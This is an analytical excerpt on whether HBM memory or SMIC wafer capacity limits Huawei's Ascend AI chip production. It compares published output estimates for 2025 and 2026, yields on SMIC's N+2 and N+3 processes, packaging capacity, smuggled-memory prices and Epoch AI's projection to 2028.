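The top row also overstates how much Huawei needed from SMIC, because it leaves out the die bank. The 13 million stacks are enough for 3.25 million dies. If 2 million of those dies came from TSMC, SMIC had to supply only 1.25 million, which takes 6,500 wafers per month for a year. If 2.9 million came from TSMC, SMIC needed only about 1,800 wafers per month. Huawei had already used some of the TSMC dies in 2024, so the true wafer requirements are higher, but the bank must still have made SMIC's low yield much less of a problem in 2025.

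### Competition for SMIC's wafers

Ascend chips have to share SMIC's advanced production lines with many other products. CSIS notes that Huawei needs the same capacity for its phones, laptops, servers and telecoms equipment. Phone chips are also better business for SMIC because they are smaller and a larger share of them work.

Rival AI chip designers, including Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit, Moore Threads and MetaX, also want wafers. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports that Cambricon plans to more than triple its 2025 output. Its best chips use the same N+2 process as the 910C, and only about 20% of its largest dies work.

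This competition for wafers would have to be severe to make logic the limit in a year when Huawei has only CXMT's memory. Huawei would then need 2,600 wafers per month, which is 13% of capacity if capacity is 20,000 wafers per month and 6% if it is 45,000. Competition matters more while Huawei still has old HBM stacks, because it would need 6,250 wafers per month, nearly a third of the 20,000. Rival AI chips also need memory, so an order that takes wafers from Ascend may take HBM from it too.

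In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the shortage of AI chips was so bad that the authorities were rationing SMIC's output and directing it to Huawei, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch*. Nikkei Asia also found that central and local governments help decide which designers get capacity, with Huawei first in line and Cambricon second. It called the lack of advanced production capacity a key bottleneck for China's AI industry.

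This is good evidence that China as a whole is short of wafers, but much weaker evidence that Huawei is, because rationing shifts dies from its competitors to Huawei. As long as Huawei's share stays above the crossover, memory still limits its Ascend output.

Huawei can have good reason to want priority for wafers even when it has no HBM left for them. It needs wafers for its phones and servers, and for the Ascend 950PR, which uses a slower kind of memory and so doesn't compete for HBM. The crossover applies only to chips that use HBM.

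McGuire questions whether SMIC has made Ascend dies in any quantity. Huawei's 2026 chips have less processing power than the 910C, which McGuire takes as a possible sign that most or all of the 910B and 910C dies came from TSMC. The output figures don't rule this out, since a stockpile of 2.9 million dies could have been enough for all the Ascend chips Huawei made through 2025.

For logic to be the limit with 2 million stacks, SMIC would have to produce fewer than 500,000 good dies a year, or about 42,000 a month. That is possible if McGuire's suspicion is right and SMIC hasn't improved since. But McGuire's own middle scenario has Huawei making a million Ascends in 2026 and two million in 2027, which would take far more dies than that. (McGuire chose it to match the high end of public estimates.)

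### Yields on SMIC's newest process

SMIC now has a denser process, N+3, and Nikkei Asia reports that Huawei's latest Ascends use it. TechInsights studied a Huawei phone chip made on N+3 and concluded in March, in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), that the process would not be viable for data-centre AI chips. These are much larger than phone chips, and TechInsights expected low yields because the process is new and SMIC lacks the most advanced lithography machines.

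With its older equipment, SMIC has to print the finest patterns in several passes. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart the same phone chip and found that N+3 packs circuits about as densely as TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process, but needs far more of this repeated patterning. They judged N+3 less mature and more expensive than N6. That fits TechInsights' expectation, although neither teardown measured the yield of an Ascend die.

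The crossover formula shows how low the yield would have to be for logic to become the limit. For a die the size of the 910B's:

| Wafers per month for Ascend | With 2 million stacks | With 4.8 million stacks |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | below 7% | below 18% |
| 20,000 | below 3% | below 6% |

Even if TechInsights is right that yields are low, CXMT's 2 million stacks alone would run out before the logic dies did, unless fewer than one die in fourteen worked. With all 4.8 million stacks, that threshold rises to 18%, which is close to CSIS's estimate for N+2, so it is less certain that memory would run out first. But most of the 4.8 million are old stacks that Huawei would put into 910Cs, which use the older process, so problems with N+3 would affect only part of the total.

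Huawei can also avoid part of the problem by making smaller dies, as it has for the Ascend 950. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (May 2026) is more hopeful about this approach and expects smaller dies, joined by advanced packaging, to allow reasonable yields and large volumes.

### Packaging capacity

There is little public evidence on how many packages China's assembly lines can start each month. Neither CSIS nor Epoch AI gives a capacity figure, though CSIS gives the share of 910Cs that survive packaging. Epoch AI calls packaging a relative strength for China, where firms such as JCET and Tongfu have decades of experience, but says its memory-based estimates would be upper bounds if packaging or logic turned out to be the limit. Tom's Hardware says packaging technology of the kind Nvidia uses remains out of China's reach, but that claim is about the lines' technical ability, not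 their capacity.

Past production gives a minimum for how many packages Huawei's lines can start in a year. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei finished 805,000 Ascends in 2025. If that is right and 80% of packages were usable, the lines started about a million that year. CXMT's 2 million stacks would fill only 250,000 910C packages, and 4.8 million would fill 600,000, so on this estimate the lines can start more packages than CXMT's memory would fill.

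Gulf News's lower production figure, 300,000 910Cs for 2025, implies about 400,000 packages started at a 75% yield. That would still be enough to use CXMT's stacks, but it wouldn't show that Huawei could package all 4.8 million in a year.

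## What output estimates and the 2026 chips show

Published estimates of how many Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025 range from 200,000 to just over 800,000, partly because the estimators disagree and partly because they count different things.

### Estimates for 2025

The lowest figure comes from the US government. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing on 12 June 2025 that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity" that year would be "at or below 200,000", according to Zafar, in *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Kessler did not name a bottleneck in the exchanges Zafar reports. Bloomberg Law's headline, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025), credits export controls, but those cover both HBM and chipmaking tools, so it doesn't show which shortage limited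 output.

It also isn't clear which chips Kessler was counting. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) described the 200,000 as what Huawei could "indigenously manufacture". If that is right, the figure may leave out chips with TSMC dies, and Huawei's total could have been much higher. But the 200,000 would still be far below the forecast of Patel and colleagues, who called the figure "significantly off the mark" and expected SMIC alone to make enough dies for almost 1.5 million chips.

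If Kessler was right about domestic capacity, and SMIC's die supply limited it, logic matters more in 2026 than the other estimates suggest. At a 75% packaging yield, 200,000 working 910Cs require about 533,000 good dies. CXMT's forecast 2 million stacks are enough for 500,000 dies. The two supplies would be nearly equal, and any foreign stacks left over from 2025 would make logic the tighter limit, unless SMIC has improved since.

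Commerce doesn't seem to have updated its estimate of Huawei's output. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), written testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026, discusses enforcement and staffing but gives no output estimate.

In May 2025, Mizuho Securities analyst Vijay Rakesh gave a much higher estimate, expecting Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascends that year. He named poor yield at SMIC, around 30% for the 910C, as a key limit, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). So analysts who expect high output don't necessarily think memory is the problem.

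In September 2025, The Japan Times carried a Bloomberg report in which sources said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double the 2025 level. That implies about 300,000 in 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Double Advanced AI Chip Production Next Year* says Huawei expected to have up to 1 million dies in 2025 across the Ascend line, including inventory. At two dies each, 300,000 910Cs would use 600,000 of them. That leaves up to 400,000 for single-die 910Bs, for a total of up to 700,000 chips before packaging losses. An estimate of 300,000 910Cs is therefore consistent with Mizuho's figure.

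McGuire's two figures are scenarios, not measurements. The table gives all the estimates in dies, counting two for each 910C and one for each older chip.

| Estimate for 2025 | Chips | What it counts | Dies in those chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, via Zafar | 200,000 or fewer | Ascend production capacity, possibly domestic only | up to 400,000 |
| Bloomberg's sources, via The Japan Times | about 300,000 | 910Cs only | 600,000 |
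| McGuire, middle scenario | 400,000 | 910Cs only | 800,000 |
| Mizuho, via TechNode | 700,000 | Shipments of the 910A, 910B and 910C | 0.7 to 1.4 million |
| McGuire, high scenario | 800,000 | 910Cs only | 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | All Ascends produced | 0.8 to 1.6 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | All Ascends, of which 653,000 are 910Cs | 1.5 million |

The close match between the last two is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Epoch AI takes several of its inputs from SemiAnalysis.

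McGuire describes 800,000 as double the highest public estimates, although Patel and colleagues had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier. A mix-up over years may explain the discrepancy. McGuire credits SemiAnalysis with forecasting that a shortage of HBM would limit output to 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. The September report by Patel and colleagues gives a similar range of 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, but for 2026. McGuire may have used a different SemiAnalysis estimate. If not, the error makes the memory shortage look severe a year too early.

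### Forecasts for 2026

Forecasts for 2026 differ even more. Patel and colleagues expected output to fall to about 300,000, assuming no smuggling. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that US officials thought Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million chips of all types, which it says closely matches Huawei's expected shipments as reported by the Wall Street Journal.

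Memory gives a quick check on these numbers, because every 910C contains eight stacks.

| Forecast for 2026 | Total chips | 910Cs among them | Stacks in those 910Cs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 250,000 to 300,000 | all | 2.0 to 2.4 million |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 430,000 | 3.4 million |
| McGuire, middle scenario | 1 million | 500,000 | 4 million |
| Bloomberg's sources, via The Japan Times | no total given | 600,000 | 4.8 million |
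| McGuire, high scenario | 2 million | 1 million | 8 million |
| US officials, via Tom's Hardware | "a few million" | all | at least 16 million |

In the last row, "a few million" means at least two million. Even that many 910Cs would need more stacks than the 13 million in the foreign stockpile, much of which Huawei had already used. The officials may have meant the number of chips Huawei's logic supply could support if memory were not a limit. The figure also calls for caution because it comes from an account of why the White House agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) cites one unnamed person for its account of the deliberations. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) challenged that decision in its December letter and said controls on both chipmaking equipment and HBM had held back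 SMIC and CXMT.

The plan for 600,000 910Cs is more believable, but it would take all 4.8 million stacks estimated earlier for 2026 even if every package worked. At an 80% packaging yield, Huawei would need 6 million.

### Does the 950PR refute the memory argument?

Epoch AI built its 1.5 million from separate estimates for each kind of memory.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
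| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that isn't HBM, possibly from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | The old foreign stockpile, which lasted longer because of memory smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The 750,000 figure is a production target, not a count of finished chips. *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* attributes it to a Huawei announcement.

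The 950PR counts against the forecast by Patel and colleagues, who had dismissed slower kinds of memory as unsuitable for leading models and for serving models at large scale. Huawei used slower memory anyway, and half of Epoch AI's total consists of chips that need no HBM. If Huawei comes close to its target, a shortage of HBM will not have stopped total Ascend output from growing.

But the other half of the total fits the memory argument well. All of Huawei's roughly 800,000 Ascends in 2025 used HBM, and only 750,000 do in 2026. Without smuggled memory, that number drops to 520,000: 280,000 910Cs from the old stock and 240,000 950DTs. All of the growth comes from the chip without HBM, which accounts for half of the units but only 31% of their combined memory bandwidth.

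A company might build such a chip even if HBM were plentiful, because cheaper memory makes sense for prefill. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia sells a chip with similar specifications, the RTX Pro 6000, and suspects that American AI companies may use it for prefill. But a shortage of HBM explains the timing better. Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR in the first quarter of 2026, when CXMT made very little HBM, and scheduled the 950DT for the fourth quarter, when CXMT was supposed to be making more. Huawei's published plans through 2029 show no further use of the slower memory, which suggests that the 950PR is a stopgap.

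### Why the 950 has smaller dies

The 950PR and 950DT each have two logic dies of about 400 mm², much smaller than the 910C's. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies to improve yield, because many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

The yield formula from the previous section shows how much a smaller die helps. The table uses the defect density from Epoch AI's phone-chip example for both die sizes. It estimates the number of whole dies per wafer with a standard approximation for rectangles on a round wafer, which also gives CSIS's figure of 80.

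| | 910C die | 950 die |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Whole dies per wafer | 80 | about 143 |
| Die yield | 18% | 35% |
| Good dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |

Each wafer gives about three and a half times as many good dies. The real gain is probably smaller because the 950 uses SMIC's newer N+3 process, which is likely to have more defects.

The 950 has less processing power than the 910C, which McGuire takes as a possible sign that SMIC is struggling. US export rules measure processing power by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The 910C performs 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 12,800. The 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a score of 8,000.

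The score is 38% lower, and the chip has 40% less logic silicon. The smaller dies can therefore explain most of the lost performance, and the two readings largely describe the same decision. N+3 is denser and should have given more performance per square millimetre, but Epoch AI notes that Huawei used some of the area for circuits that make the chip easier to program. Neither reading shows that logic limits the number of chips, because Huawei accepted weaker chips in return for more of them when it shrank the dies.

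Huawei gave the 950DT less processing power per gigabyte of HBM than the 910C, which suggests that good dies are not piling up unused. A company with spare logic dies and too little HBM would be expected to do the opposite. The 910C's score is 100 points per gigabyte, while the 950DT's is 83 in the 96 GB version and 56 in the 144 GB version. This is only a hint, because Huawei designed the 950DT for work in which bandwidth matters more than arithmetic.

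Epoch AI's forecast also requires a lot of wafers, about 10,000 a month. With an 80% packaging yield, the 1.07 million 950s need about 2.7 million good dies, or roughly 4,500 wafers a month at 50 good dies per wafer. The 430,000 910Cs need another 5,600 a month at CSIS's 16 good dies per wafer, less whatever remains of the TSMC die bank. If the yield on N+3 is half what the table assumes, the total rises to nearly 15,000.

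Both totals fall between Morgan Stanley's 7,000 wafers a month for 2025 and 18,000 for 2027, so the forecast is feasible but leaves little spare capacity. The finished chips would contain 3 million dies. Bloomberg's sources, cited in The Japan Times, said Huawei planned for at most 1.6 million in 2026, just over half that number. Huawei may have raised its plan since then, which smaller dies would allow. If it hasn't, Epoch AI's estimate is too high, and a limited supply of logic dies could be the reason. Each extra 950PR uses SMIC wafers but no HBM, so SMIC's output matters more to the total as Huawei relies more on that chip.

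### Memory prices in late 2026

The most recent evidence of a memory shortage comes from the black market. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information in which a Shenzhen chip broker said the price of a unit of HBM3E had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. Huawei has reportedly asked some customers to find their own memory, and told some that its next flagship, the 960DT, will run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, despite the export controls.

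At $4,000 each, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost $16,000. Epoch AI had assumed the whole chip would sell for around $20,000 and valued smuggled HBM at $15 per gigabyte, or $1,440 for the 96 GB version. If the broker's price is typical, Huawei would have to charge far more for a 950DT with smuggled memory, or leave the buyer to supply the memory.

The sourcing is thin. Stan quotes TechRadar's objection that the report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes. Brokers also have an interest in making the goods sound scarce. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the export rules, and SK Hynix says it hasn't supplied Huawei since 2020. Huawei's request to its customers is better evidence than the price, because a manufacturer with enough memory would have little reason to ask. However, the account of that request also comes from unnamed people.

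The price could have risen for reasons that have little to do with Huawei. Memory is in short supply worldwide, and Epoch AI reports that even Nvidia, which has the largest allocation of HBM, is cutting the memory in next year's flagship chip because of cost and limited supply. Tougher enforcement can also push up smugglers' prices. According to Kessler, his bureau's penalties for export violations rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Separating these causes would require the price of the same stacks outside China. The cause matters for judging the export controls but matters less for Huawei's production, because a missing stack delays a chip whether Huawei can't get it or can't afford it.

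Nobody knows how much memory smugglers bring in. Epoch AI's estimate of 80,000 950DTs built with smuggled memory would require about 400,000 stacks, allowing for packaging losses. Epoch AI treated unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung parts as smuggling income, and it calls the result highly speculative. Patel and colleagues believed that this trade had stopped by September 2025, because the revenue had returned to normal. The estimate also depends on the price of memory. A 24 GB stack at $4,000 costs about $167 per gigabyte, eleven times what Epoch AI assumed. If the distributors' prices rose by even part of that difference, the same revenue would represent much less memory.

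### Epoch AI's projection to 2028

Epoch AI's model assumes that HBM remains the binding constraint through 2028, so its results can't be used as evidence for that claim. In the model, CXMT devotes 100,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2028, and Huawei's share of the output falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% as rival chip designers compete for it.

The projection measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. With every source of memory included, Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 equal 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts Huawei at 1% to 2% of US production, according to Feith of the Hudson Institute. If Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects it to produce about a million H100 equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year.

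Epoch AI then splits the gap between Nvidia and a Huawei that relies on Chinese HBM into two factors, which multiply together.

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

Weaker chips account for about a fifth of the gap in 2026 and nearly half in 2028, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. Memory is still the slightly larger factor in 2028.

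The figure of 9 depends heavily on how much memory Nvidia puts in its Rubin Ultra chip. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB, although early reports gave 1 TB. With 1 TB, the chip would have less computing power per gigabyte, and Nvidia's advantage on that measure would be much smaller. So Huawei's chips appear to be getting relatively worse partly because Nvidia is using scarce memory more sparingly.

Huawei could do the same and pair each gigabyte with more computing power. But each chip would then need more logic silicon, and Epoch AI warns that the bottleneck could move from memory to SMIC's wafers.
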